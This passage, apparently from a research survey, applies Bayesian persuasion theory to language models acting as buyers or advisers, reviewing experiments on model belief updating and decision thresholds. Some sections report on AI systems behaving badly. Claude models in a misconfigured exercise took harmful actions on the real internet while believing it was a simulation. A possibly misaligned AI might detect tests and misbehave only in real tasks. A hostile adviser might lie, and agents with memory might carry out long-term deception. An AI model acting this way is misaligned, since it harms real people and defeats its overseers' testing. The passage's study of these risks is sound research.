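A Bayesian customer considers why she received this message and not another. A model can do the same only if it has information about the rule that selected its context. If an operator commits in advance to a program for selecting documents, and the model has a reliable description of that program, the operator is close to Kamenica and Gentzkow's committed sender. The model then does no worse on average than it would with no message. A planning agent that chooses the text for each call as it goes has not committed to a rule.

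The sender could describe its own policy in the message. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) builds a method for language models on this idea, without requiring the sender to commit in advance or share a prior with the receiver. For example, a car seller might tell the buyer to assume an 80% chance that the seller is lying if the car is bad. The method chooses these probabilities to make the message as persuasive as possible.

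In the running example, the seller would state that it recommends half of its bad items. A model that accepts this description buys the recommended item. But the seller can send the same text with every bad item, and the model then buys everything. In theory, the description is therefore cheap talk like the rest of the message, though He and colleagues find that the description generally makes language models more likely to agree.

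A model might also learn the selection rule during training if it sees many messages from the same sender along with their outcomes. Lin and Chen's results on learning receivers then apply, but only while the model keeps learning. Once developers freeze the model, a seller that was honest during training can recommend every product. Lin and Chen's limit on the sender's payoff doesn't protect the frozen model, because the limit depends on the receiver's swap regret, which grows with each bad purchase.

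### Whether the model sees a record

Unlike Best and Quigley's customers, a fresh model call receives the seller's record only if someone puts it in the context. Without the record, the model's interaction with an uncommitted seller is one-period cheap talk, and the outcome depends on how the model treats unsupported claims.

| What the purchasing model has to go on | Chance of a sale | Average gain from purchases |
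|---|---|---|
| No record, and it doubts the seller | 0 | 0 |
| No record, and it assumes the seller is honest | 1 | −1/3 |
| A full, accurate record | at most 1/3 | at most 1/3 |
| A lenient rating in place of the record | nearly 2/3 | almost 0 |

The figures for the record and the rating rest on the assumptions that the seller is patient, that the model reasons like Best and Quigley's customers, and that the seller doesn't control the record. A planning agent that assembles the context could include only the favourable entries, much as Bird and Frug's agent chooses which reading to disclose.

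Developers have other reasons to leave memory out. *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied* (2025) argues that memory makes complex deception easier, because an agent that deceives people over a long period must keep track of what it did and what it told them. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses agents that can credibly forget. A seller could show such an agent an invention, knowing that the agent will delete the information if they don't reach a deal. Forgetting also prevents shared information from building reputations, which the paper counts as an advantage in bargaining. It is a drawback for a receiver facing an uncommitted sender, because the sender no longer has a reputation to lose.

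### Wrong priors and false surroundings

A model's prior depends on its training and instructions and may differ from the sender's. If the purchasing model is too optimistic about the items, a committed seller that knows this can exploit it as it would a customer with the wrong prior, even if the model understands the seller's policy.

Training may also affect what a model believes about its surroundings. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models took part in security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment let them reach the real internet. Nobody was trying to manipulate the models, so the incidents are evidence about how they handle a false description, but only indirect evidence about how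 they would fare against a strategic sender.

The models tended to discount evidence that the description was wrong. Anthropic showed separate copies of one model, Claude Mythos 5, the outputs from its session one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the session, the model clearly recognised such signs in its written reasoning for only about 1% of its actions. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to act as they did because they believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought their reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that justified their actions.

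The model's stated beliefs also predicted its behaviour poorly. Anthropic replayed the session from the point where the model was about to commit to a harmful plan. Stronger evidence that the surroundings were real raised the share of replies acknowledging that they might be from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time either way. In a further test, one line stating that the system was on the public internet always stopped the original plan, though in 22% of runs the model looked for a simulated way to carry it out. In the theory, the customer changes her action when her belief crosses a threshold. A sender or overseer who estimated this model's threshold from its stated beliefs could be badly wrong.

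Anthropic did not find a single cause, but it notes that many of its training environments are simulations, so its models may lean towards concluding that they are in one whenever they are uncertain. Its newer models showed less biased reasoning. If a model starts with such a prior, a sender needs little further persuasion to convince it that its actions have no real effects.

### Designers who limit what an AI can see

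A designer may have good reasons to keep an AI unsure whether its surroundings are real. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, study a designer who wants to use an AI that may be misaligned, meaning its objective conflicts with the designer's. The designer commits to a testing procedure and makes the AI forget earlier tasks, so it can't tell a test from the real task.

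In a simplified version with the customer's numbers, one task in three is real, and the AI gains 1 by misbehaving in a real task and loses 1 by misbehaving in a test. It misbehaves only if it thinks the task is real with probability at least 1/2. The designer should therefore reveal nothing, because the AI then puts that probability at 1/3 and behaves well every time. In the full model, according to Fudenberg and Liang's summary, a designer who can run enough tests gets the best possible outcome, because a misaligned AI either reveals its misalignment or behaves well to avoid detection.

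*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) notes that such testing relies on the AI being unable to recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars defeated emissions tests because their software could detect when the cars were being tested. The method also relies on the AI behaving better when it suspects a test. Anthropic's incidents suggest that a model may instead behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation, if it thinks harm there doesn't count.

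In the working paper *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much information a designer should give an AI that may be either helpful or hostile. The AI is the sender because it advises the designer, who then decides which patients to treat. The designer has the same payoffs as the customer: 1 for treating a patient who needs it, −1 for treating one who doesn't, and 0 for not treating.

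The designer knows what share of patients need treatment and lets the AI see an attribute that divides them into groups. The AI reports how many patients in each group need treatment. A helpful AI tells the truth, while a hostile one picks the most harmful report consistent with the known overall share.

Suppose 30% of patients need treatment, and the attribute singles out 10% of all patients. In the best case, everyone in this group needs treatment and the AI reports this, so the designer gains 0.1. In the worst case, none of them needs treatment but the AI reports that they all do, so the designer loses 0.1. The AI can't get the designer to treat the other 90%, because at least half of them would have to need treatment. That would be 45% of all patients, which is more than the known 30%. The designer can limit the damage by keeping the group small.

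When fewer than a third of patients need treatment, enlarging the group increases the possible loss and the possible gain by the same amount. A designer who weights the best and worst cases by the chance that the AI is helpful or hostile should therefore single out the full 30% if the AI is more likely to be helpful, and otherwise give it no information.

A hostile AI has more room to lie when the share of patients who need treatment is closer to half. If 40% need treatment and the attribute singles out 40%, the AI can report that two thirds of the other 60% need treatment, which agrees with the known share. The designer loses 0.6 if none of that 60% actually needs treatment, and gains 0.4 in the best case. A group of just under 20% limits both the gain and the loss to about 0.2. Fudenberg and Liang's results imply that the designer should choose the 40% group if the chance of a hostile AI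 is below 1/3, the smaller group if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and no information if it is above 1/2.

The model covers a single decision, so the AI can't build up trust and exploit it later. It also assumes that both kinds of AI already know the truth about the patients, so nobody can mislead them. Restricting a real system's data can limit the harm it does as an adviser, but it also leaves the system with less to check other people's claims against, which can make the system easier to deceive.

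## Experiments with language models as receivers

The seller's customer is assumed to start from the right prior, know the signal structure, update by Bayes' rule and buy once her belief reaches 1/2. Experiments can show how closely a language model in her place would fit these assumptions. Most test only one or two of them, and the earliest used small models that newer ones now outperform.

### Changing a model's opinion

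In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Zirui Cheng and Jiaxuan You had one language model try to persuade another of controversial claims. They took 475 cases from an Anthropic dataset, the website debate.org, the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and Perspectrum, a dataset built from online debates. The receiver stated its position on a seven-point scale from "strongly oppose" to "strongly support". The sender argued for the claim for one or three rounds, and its gain was the rise in the receiver's score. The main receiver was Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024.

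| Sender | Average gain in one round | Average gain in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |

Cheng and You also trained a small sender, Llama-3.2-3B, by reinforcement learning on about 2,700 cases. Its reward was the change in the score of a frozen receiver, Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested the sender on two other receivers. Each cell in the next table gives the average gain in one round and then in three.

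| Receiver | Small sender, untrained | Small sender, trained | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01, 0.21 | 0.03, 0.38 | 0.23, 1.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.71, 0.86 | 0.71, 1.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.21, 1.34 | 1.45, 1.67 | 1.48, 1.81 |

In a single round, the choice of receiver affected persuasion far more than the choice of sender. Even the untrained sender moved Mistral-7B by 1.21 points, about five times as far as DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B. Training made the sender more persuasive with all three receivers, including the two not used in training. A patient sender could therefore train on one cheap model and use the skill on another.

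Some of these gains are larger than a sender should get from a Bayesian receiver. Suppose the receiver's position is its belief in the claim, rounded to the nearest of seven evenly spaced steps. The sender's payoff then rises in equal steps with the receiver's belief, and its concave envelope, which limits what the sender can get on average, is never more than one step above it. So if the receiver has the right prior and knows the signal structure, the sender's average gain can't exceed one point, however many rounds there are. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that limit with all three receivers in three rounds, and with Mistral-7B in a single round. Perhaps the receivers believed the messages too readily, started out too sceptical, or used the scale unevenly. The data don't show which explanation is right, because most of the claims have no settled answer to compare the final opinions with.

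The experiment borrows its framework from Kamenica and Gentzkow, but its sender sees the state before writing and is not committed to a signal structure. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) argues that language models giving advice usually lack this commitment too, and therefore uses cheap talk as its benchmark. A customer who understood cheap talk would ignore a seller that praises everything. Llama-3.1-8B came close to doing this in single rounds, while Mistral-7B did the opposite. The comparison is loose, though, because a written argument can contain facts and reasoning that the receiver can check.

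Cheng and You compare two further results with the theory. Gains were generally larger when the receiver already had medium or high confidence in the claim. The seller's gain is likewise largest when the customer starts just below her threshold, but a seven-point scale has six thresholds, so the prediction is less precise here. Stronger senders also varied their messages more from round to round, which Cheng and You interpret as adaptive disclosure. But they measured the similarity of the wording, and a sender can reword a message without revealing anything new.

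As a check that the main receiver was a plausible stand-in for a person, 45 people judged 149 transcripts in which DeepSeek-R1 tried to persuade it. They found that its opinion generally moved in a reasonable direction and by a reasonable amount. This makes it unlikely that the receiver was badly malfunctioning, but it is weak evidence that the receiver follows Bayes' rule, because people don't reliably follow the rule themselves.

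### Judging trials

A receiver loses nothing by giving a wrong opinion. Cheng and colleagues instead had their receivers choose between two actions, one of them correct, which is closer to the customer's choice. They split trial transcripts from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, into separate pieces of evidence. A language model plays the court, seeing all the evidence over three rounds and deciding after each round whether to convict. The evidence most favourable to conviction comes first in one condition and last in the other.

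After the first round, GPT-5, instructed to update by Bayes' rule, convicted in 87% of cases when the strongest evidence came first and in 22% when it came last. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 47% and 31%. These gaps don't violate the rules of probability, because the court had seen different evidence in the two conditions by that point. They show how much a sender gains by choosing what a receiver sees before it acts. If the sender uses a fresh call to the model each time, it may never have to supply the remaining two thirds of the evidence.

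The third round is the stricter test because a Bayesian court's final belief can't depend on the order of the evidence. Cheng and colleagues report that every model they tested, large or small, was more inclined to convict when the strongest evidence came first. They compare this to people who commit to an early conclusion and then discount evidence against it.

They also compared the models' stated beliefs with calculated posteriors, using trials in which the pieces of evidence were roughly independent. The large models' beliefs correlated moderately with the calculated ones, and the small models' beliefs less so. The calculation used another language model's ratings of how strong each piece of evidence was. Errors in those ratings, which came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, may therefore explain some of the disagreement, though human raters largely agreed with them. Llama-3.1-8B responded weakly even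 to strong evidence, so it may have resisted DeepSeek-R1 in the debates because it reacts little to arguments of any quality, and not because it detected flaws in DeepSeek-R1's arguments.

Large models could also follow other updating rules when instructed. When the strongest evidence came first, telling GPT-5 to keep its belief close to a fixed reference point lowered its first-round conviction rate from 87% to 26%. Whoever writes the instructions can thus change how a model weighs evidence as well as its objective. Small models followed such rules poorly until Cheng and colleagues trained them to.

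Finally, they trained small models to act as prosecutors. Those that practised against receivers with varied biases changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than those that practised only against Bayesian receivers, even when the receiver was GPT-5-mini. The varied training seems to have taught them to stress causal links, anticipate objections and handle weak evidence carefully. The improvement is modest, but the prosecutors did not know which bias a particular receiver had.

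### Slogans and promises

The seller's customer starts with a fixed prior, and only the signal structure can change her beliefs. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds a *framing*, a message such as a slogan that doesn't depend on the state but changes the receiver's prior. A slogan that made the customer overestimate the share of good items would let the seller recommend more bad ones.

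Framing is risky for a sender that can't adjust its signal structure afterwards. Suppose the seller always recommends half of its bad items, and a clumsy slogan lowers the customer's prior from 1/3 to 0.33. A recommendation then leaves her belief that the item is good just below 1/2, and the seller loses every sale. If it could adjust, it would recommend 49% of the bad items and lose almost nothing. Dütting and colleagues prove more generally that a small change in the framed prior can make the sender's payoff jump when the signal structure is fixed, but that the payoff changes smoothly when the sender chooses the framing and signal structure together.

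In their case study, an advertiser picks a slogan for a clothing line and a rule for discounts. Language models (GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4) estimate what consumers would believe after reading each slogan, and search for better ones. The procedure found effective combinations of slogan and discount rule. Because the models were simulating human shoppers, the study is only indirect evidence that a slogan would shift the prior of a model that is itself the buyer.

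Nonbinding promises can also change what models do. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), 19,200 pairs of small models played four simple games for ten rounds. In half of the pairs, each player sent the other a one-sentence message before every move. Players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. The effect was large for two of the four models and small for the other two, and messages made play less stable in five of 96 comparisons.

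In one of the games, the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always lowers a player's payoff in the current round, so a short-lived player would refuse to cooperate whatever the message. Messages did make cooperation more common, but this needn't be a mistake, because these players had future rounds to consider. A clearer failure occurred in Harmony, a game where the same action is best in every round whatever the other player does. Without messages, both players changed their action every round in 591 of the 600 pairs that used the model Qwen 2.5 7B. Models of this size can therefore fail to take the best action even when no fact is hidden from them.

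### Whether beliefs average to the prior

The seller's limit of 2/3 comes from Bayes plausibility. When beliefs change over time, the corresponding requirement is the *martingale property*, which holds if the expected future belief always equals the present one. A sender can profit if a model's beliefs violate this property.

The seller's limit is twice the average posterior, because every sale needs a posterior of at least 1/2. Now suppose the seller's messages raise the model's belief by d on average. The limit becomes

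2(1/3 + d) = 2/3 + 2d,

and since all the extra sales are of bad items, the customer's average gain falls from zero to −2d. With d = 0.05, the seller can sell 77% of the time and the customer loses 0.1 per item. With d = 1/6, the seller can sell everything. An average shift downwards lowers the limit instead. Shifts may also add up within a single prompt. If every message raised a model's belief by two percentage points whatever its content, nine messages would take it from 1/3 to above 1/2.

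A Bayesian's current belief should not predict the direction in which it will later change. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested this property on artificial tasks, such as predicting draws from a bell curve, and found substantial violations. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used forecasting questions, debates from r/ChangeMyView and decisions on academic papers. They measured whether the belief a model expressed early in its reasoning predicted the direction of later changes. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, higher initial beliefs went with larger upward changes. On r/ChangeMyView, an initial belief ten points higher meant about one extra point of upward movement per step.

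This tendency doesn't necessarily help a seller. It entrenches a model's initial belief, so a customer who begins at 1/3 might become harder to persuade. A score of zero wouldn't guarantee that a model is safe either, because the score measures only how the change in belief varies with the initial belief. A model that always moved up by five percentage points would score zero and still let the seller sell 77% of the time. The experiment also measured only changes from the model's own reasoning, with no sender involved.

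Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, the main receiver in the debate experiment. They had it answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers visible. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers before settling, even though it received no new evidence. This complicates the three-round debates, in which one receiver continues throughout. A continuing Bayesian receiver is equivalent to a series of new ones who read the same log, but the two setups may differ for a language model because its earlier answers can change its later ones.

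*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) finds that when a model has to infer its opponent's type in a repeated game, its belief updates resemble Bayes' rule less and less as the rounds go by. This suggests that a fresh call to a model might update better than a long-running one, though it would lack the long-running one's record of earlier rounds.

### Tests on newer models

A short-lived receiver reads one message and stops. The beliefs that should average to its prior, one for each message it might have received, therefore arise in separate conversations. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, ran a test of this kind on seven models in October 2026. In one item, three sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close, and the reader must judge from their track records how careful each of them is. Separate calls ask for

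- the chance that the plant will close,
- the chance that one source, a newspaper, is careful, and
- the chance that the plant will close if the newspaper is careful, and if it is careless.

The newspaper has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The correct answers are 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it is not, and their weighted average equals the overall chance of 30.7%: 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. This is Bayes plausibility, with a reliable report on the newspaper in place of the seller's message.

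Potash measured the gap, in log-odds, between each model's direct answer and the average of its conditional answers. For probabilities near 1/2, a gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points. The table's third column shows whether the conditional answers tended to be higher or lower than the direct one. The last column gives the seller's highest possible chance of a sale in the running example if the customer's beliefs departed from a prior of 1/3 in the same direction and by the same amount.

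| Model | Average size of the gap | Tendency of the conditional answers | Seller's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.01 above | 67% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.01 below | 66% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.08 below | 63% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.05 below | 64% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.11 above | 72% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.07 above | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.14 below | 61% |

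For the two most consistent models, the limit hardly changes. For the others, larger errors in both directions offset each other in the average, since most of the lasting inconsistency varied from item to item. A sender that could test its messages on a copy of the model would look for the cases where the errors favor it. On claims that combined several facts, with the reliability of the sources described only in words, Gemini 3.8 Flash had an upward tendency of 0.32, which would put the seller's limit at 82%. The samples were small, and none of the text came from a sender trying to mislead, so these limits illustrate scale and are not forecasts.

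Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models' probability estimates contradict each other much more often across conversations than within one. They asked models for the probabilities of related future events and checked whether the answers were consistent with one another. When they asked in separate conversations, they found contradictions in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every model and rule they tested. Within a single conversation, they found contradictions in 10% of scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The test counts contradictions of any size, which partly explains why its results look so much worse than Potash's small average gaps. It also used older models.

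In a second test, Filbry and colleagues invented families of proteins and gave each model the prior, the exact probabilities of every experimental result, and the results themselves. This put the model in the position of a customer who knows the signal structure. Models that had to answer immediately updated badly. When allowed to reason first, recent models came close to the exact posterior in the simpler version of the task. In a harder version, where the posterior has no exact formula, Gemini 2.5 Pro reported the output of simulations it had never run. Once it could execute code, it got close to the right answer.

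Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, had already found that larger models update more consistently, even before any training to follow instructions. The newer results suggest that settings also matter. The same purchasing model might do the seller's arithmetic correctly with reasoning switched on and fail with it off. In Potash's test, however, the two most consistent models reasoned the least, and longer reasoning on the same question made no model measurably more consistent.

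### From beliefs to actions

Even a model with a correct posterior may not act on it as the theory assumes. Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this link in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* with three kinds of decision: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, whether to vote against a suspect in the party game Werewolf, and which of two conditions from social science experiments to prioritise. For each case, they asked a model for its probability estimate and for a series of decisions. Some prompts stated a threshold directly, such as "act if the probability is at least 20%". Others implied the same threshold through the losses from errors or the payoffs of a bet.

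For the most capable models, a single underlying belief predicted most of the answers, and the stated probability was a good measure of that belief. GPT-5.6 Terra acted at thresholds close to the ones in its instructions. Weaker models often acted at different thresholds, which varied with the wording of the prompt. Many needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet. If such wording raised the customer's threshold from 1/2 to 0.6, the seller would make a sale 56% of the time under the best committed policy, instead of 67%. Other wording could lower the threshold and help the seller.

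These results look better than those from Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, where a model's stated doubts about its surroundings barely affected what it did. In these experiments, the decisions were short and self-contained, the prompt stated the payoffs, and the model had no long-running task to abandon. The situation of an agent with one narrow subtask is closer to these experiments than to the incidents.

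Copies of the same model can still disagree about the same case. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about a case several times from scratch, and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. In the theory, all customers reach the same posterior from the same message, so the seller can aim for exactly 1/2. If the customers were copies of a model whose posteriors were spread evenly around 1/2, only half of them would buy.

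This scatter protects the customer if each item gets a single decision, because the seller has to leave a margin and recommend fewer bad items. It harms the customer if the seller can call the model again about the same item. A fresh copy has no record of an earlier refusal, and if each copy buys independently with probability 1/2, three attempts produce at least one purchase with probability 7/8. None of these experiments let the sender repeat a call. The simulated car buyers who faced a language-model planner decided in sequence, but each decided only once and saw the earlier buyers' choices.

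## What limits the receivers' vulnerability

Even with flawless beliefs, a purchasing model gains nothing when the seller commits to the information policy that is best for the seller, because the model buys as soon as it expects buying to be no worse than not buying. The simplest protection is to raise the model's threshold for buying.

### A stricter threshold

The customer's own payoffs put her action threshold at 1/2. Suppose a designer wraps the purchasing model in a program that buys only if the model's posterior is at least t, with t above 1/2, and the seller knows this. Posteriors average to the prior μ₀, and every sale needs a posterior of at least t, so the chance of a sale can't exceed

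μ₀/t.

The seller reaches this limit by recommending every good item and just enough bad ones to bring the posterior down to t. A share 1 − t of the items it sells is then bad, so the chance of a mistaken purchase is

μ₀(1 − t)/t.

| Threshold t | Bad items the seller can recommend | Chance of a sale | Chance of a mistaken purchase | Customer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
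| 0.8 | 12.5% | 0.42 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.32 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three quarters of the mistakes. The customer still gets every good item, so she loses nothing by using the stricter rule with this seller.

But this protection depends on a threat to refuse purchases that would benefit the customer. If the seller offered a posterior of 0.6, buying would gain the customer 0.2 on average, yet the rule would still require her to refuse. A short-lived customer choosing for herself would buy, and a seller that expected this would go back to recommending half of its bad items. The rule therefore has to be fixed in advance by somebody who outlasts the customer.

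*Information Bargaining* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a question of who makes the first offer. A seller that commits first in effect makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, and the customer accepts any policy that is no worse for her than silence. If the customer commits first, she can set the terms. In one of the paper's examples, she listens only if the seller's policy gives her at least as much as it gives the seller. A seller that recommends a share x of its bad items gets (1 + 2x)/3 and leaves the customer (1 − 2x)/3, so only complete honesty (x = 0) meets her condition, and each side gets 1/3. When the seller commits first, its best policy earns it 2/3. It knows just as much about the items in either case, so the extra 1/3 comes from moving first.

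Lin and colleagues also had language models play such games. With OpenAI's o3, a side that always made the proposal averaged 0.66 out of a possible 2/3. When the roles alternated, the final proposer averaged 0.49. They prompted the models to be rational and self-interested, so the experiment mainly tests whether the models can work out the logic of the game. Lin and colleagues argue that a receiver's refusal is rational because it can force the sender to reveal more later. This reason doesn't apply to a model that handles a single call, so its designer must commit it to refusing.

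A strict threshold becomes expensive when the advice is honest but fallible. Suppose an adviser calls each item good or bad and is right 90% of the time. After "good", the customer's posterior is

0.3/(0.3 + 0.067) = 0.82.

Following this advice gains the customer 0.23 per item. She follows it if her threshold is 0.8 but ignores all of it if her threshold is 0.95, because an honest adviser would have to be right 97% of the time to meet the higher threshold. Against a strategic seller, raising the threshold from 0.82 to 0.95 gains her only another 0.06 per item, so the increase is worthwhile only if about four in five items come from strategic sellers. If two honest advisers with independent errors agreed, her confidence would rise to 0.98, but a seller that controls both channels can fake the agreement.

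The threshold can also fail if the posterior is wrong. A model that treats the seller as honest will output a posterior of 1 after every recommendation, which passes any threshold. A stricter threshold can offset a smaller bias. If the seller's messages raise the model's belief by 0.05 on average, the customer loses 0.10 per item with a threshold of 0.5 but gains 0.19 with a threshold of 0.8. Capable models already follow stated thresholds fairly well, but it is safer to set the threshold in the program's code, where the seller's text can't change it.

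### Customers the seller cannot tell apart

Strict customers can protect others when the seller can't tell them apart. Suppose half of the customers have a threshold of 1/2 and half have a threshold of 0.8. If the seller aims for a posterior of 1/2, it sells to the easy-going customers two thirds of the time and never to the strict ones, so it makes a sale a third of the time on average. If it aims for 0.8, it sells to everyone 42% of the time. The seller therefore chooses 0.8, and the easy-going customers gain 0.25 each. It does so whenever more than three in eight customers are strict.

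In *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2017) prove that the seller gains nothing by asking customers how strict they are. One signal structure for everybody can achieve anything that tailoring information to receivers' reports could. If strict customers got better information, easy-going customers would claim to be strict. The result covers receivers with two actions whose payoffs are linear in the state. In a 2016 working version, Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues show that it fails with more actions. They also find that, for many common distributions of thresholds, the sender discloses more if every receiver becomes more reluctant to act.

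A designer could use this by running copies of a model with different thresholds. The protection disappears if the seller can recognise the strict copies, for example from a version number, because the seller can then give the other copies its usual worthless advice.

### An outside source

A customer may also know something about the item itself. Suppose she reads a private review that is right with probability q, and the seller knows q but can't see the review. Let μ be the probability she would give to the item being good based on the seller's message alone. After a good review she buys if μ is at least 1 − q, and after a bad one only if μ is at least q. The seller can then either persuade her to buy whatever the review says or rely on good reviews for some of its sales.

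| Chance that the review is right | Customer's gain from the review alone | Her gain with the seller's best policy as well | Chance of a sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| 0.7 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.48 |
| 0.9 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

With a review that is 60% or 70% accurate, the seller does best by making its recommendation strong enough to overcome a bad review. The review then has the same effect as a stricter threshold for buying, and it helps the customer even when it would be useless on its own. With a 75% accurate review, a customer who has seen a good review needs little further persuasion, so the seller changes its strategy. Five times out of six, it leaves her belief at 0.25, where she buys only after a good review and is then just willing to. Otherwise, it raises her belief to 0.75, and she buys even after a bad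 review. She gains exactly as much as she would from the review alone. A more accurate review can therefore leave her worse off. The seller switches strategies when the accuracy, q, reaches about 0.71, and her gain then drops from 0.20 to 0.04.

*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) shows how a sender who doesn't know the receiver's outside source beforehand can learn about it from the receiver's actions. The seller tries messages of different strengths and records how often customers buy good and bad items. With a 70% review, the purchase rate for good items jumps from 0 to 70% when the message is strong enough to bring μ to 0.3, and to 100% when it brings μ to 0.7. The seller can use the positions and sizes of these jumps to infer what the outside source tells customers.

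Learning this way is slow. The sender's total shortfall over T rounds, compared with knowing the source from the start, grows roughly as T^(3/4), so cutting the average shortfall tenfold takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. Computing the final policy can also take exponential time. Vurankaya and Topcu assume that the source never changes and that the sender knows the prior and the receiver's payoffs. A designer would break the first assumption by giving a purchasing model several outside sources and rotating them.

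### News that arrives later

Outside information may arrive only after the receiver has to decide. *Dynamic Persuasion with Outside Information* (Bizzotto, Rüdiger and Vigier, 2020) studies a receiver who can accept an offer, reject it or wait for news until a deadline. Waiting is attractive when news is on its way, so the receiver may need to be more confident that the offer is good to accept it before the deadline than at the deadline.

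For example, suppose refusing is worth 1 to the customer, a good item 2 and a bad one 0, so compared with refusing, buying still gains or loses her 1. There are two periods, and both sides value a payoff in the second at 90% of the same payoff in the first. Between the periods, news exposes a bad item with some probability and never makes a good one look bad.

If the news exposes 30% of bad items, the customer's threshold in the first period rises from 0.5 to 0.57. The seller persuades her at once, and she gains 0.09 on average. If the news exposes 50% of them, her threshold rises to 0.69, and the seller does better by not persuading her at once. The seller instead moves her belief to either 0 or 0.41, which is just high enough for her to wait. In the second period her threshold returns to 0.5, and she buys unless the news has exposed the item. She gains nothing in this case, even though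 the news exposes more bad items.

Bizzotto and colleagues prove that this reversal is possible more generally. With this kind of news, the seller delays only if the news has intermediate accuracy, the deadline is close enough, and both sides are patient enough. If the news can only confirm good items, the seller never delays.

None of this directly helps a short-lived receiver, because she gives no weight to the next period. In the example with 50% news, even a customer who values the second period at 80% of the first keeps her threshold at 0.5. Later news protects a one-call model only if the surrounding program delays the decision until the news arrives, which also delays good purchases.

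### Rival senders

Suppose the seller has a rival that earns 1 whenever the customer doesn't buy. Each commits to a public test of the item, and the customer sees both results. When the seller's usual policy leaves her belief at 1/2, she buys and the rival gets nothing, so the rival gains by revealing the quality of exactly those items. When her belief is between 0 and 1/2, she refuses, and the seller gains by revealing the truth. The only beliefs that neither side wants to change are 0 and 1, so the customer learns the truth and gains 1/3.

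*Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) gives the general reason, which is that each sender can always reveal the state, so it never accepts less than it would get from full revelation. Since one sender's gain is another's loss, no sender can get more than that.

Conflict between the senders' interests matters more than the number of senders. If the second sender is another shop that earns a commission on the same sale, both will leave the customer's belief at 1/2, and she gains nothing. Full disclosure is also an equilibrium, since neither shop can take back what the other reveals, but neither has an incentive to move towards it. *Collective Sampling* (Zhou, 2023) studies senders who keep releasing information until all of them agree to stop. Adding senders or making their interests less aligned then leads to more disclosure, because any one of them can insist on continuing.

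Matthew Gentzkow and Emir Kamenica published two analyses of competition among senders in 2017. According to *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* (2020), one shows that adding senders can't reduce the information revealed in their model. The other identifies the condition on what senders can reveal that determines whether competition produces more information than collusion. *Multi-Sender Bayesian Persuasion with Imperfect Information* (2026) describes the effect of competition as depending on the information environment.

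Competition between senders can fail to inform receivers. Suppose an item is good only if two hidden parts match, and the seller can test only one part while a rival can test only the other. Neither test alone gives any clue to the item's quality, so if one of them stays silent, the other has nothing useful to reveal. Both staying silent is therefore an equilibrium, even though their interests are opposed and the two tests together would fully reveal the quality.

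Competition can also protect the customer when she has time for only one sender. Suppose two shops announce their recommendation policies, and she chooses one to listen to and buy from. If one recommends half of its bad items, the other can win her business by recommending only 40% of its own, and the undercutting continues until neither recommends any. *Reaping the Informational Surplus in Bayesian Persuasion* finds that two senders are enough for full disclosure when the receiver gets only one sender's signal.

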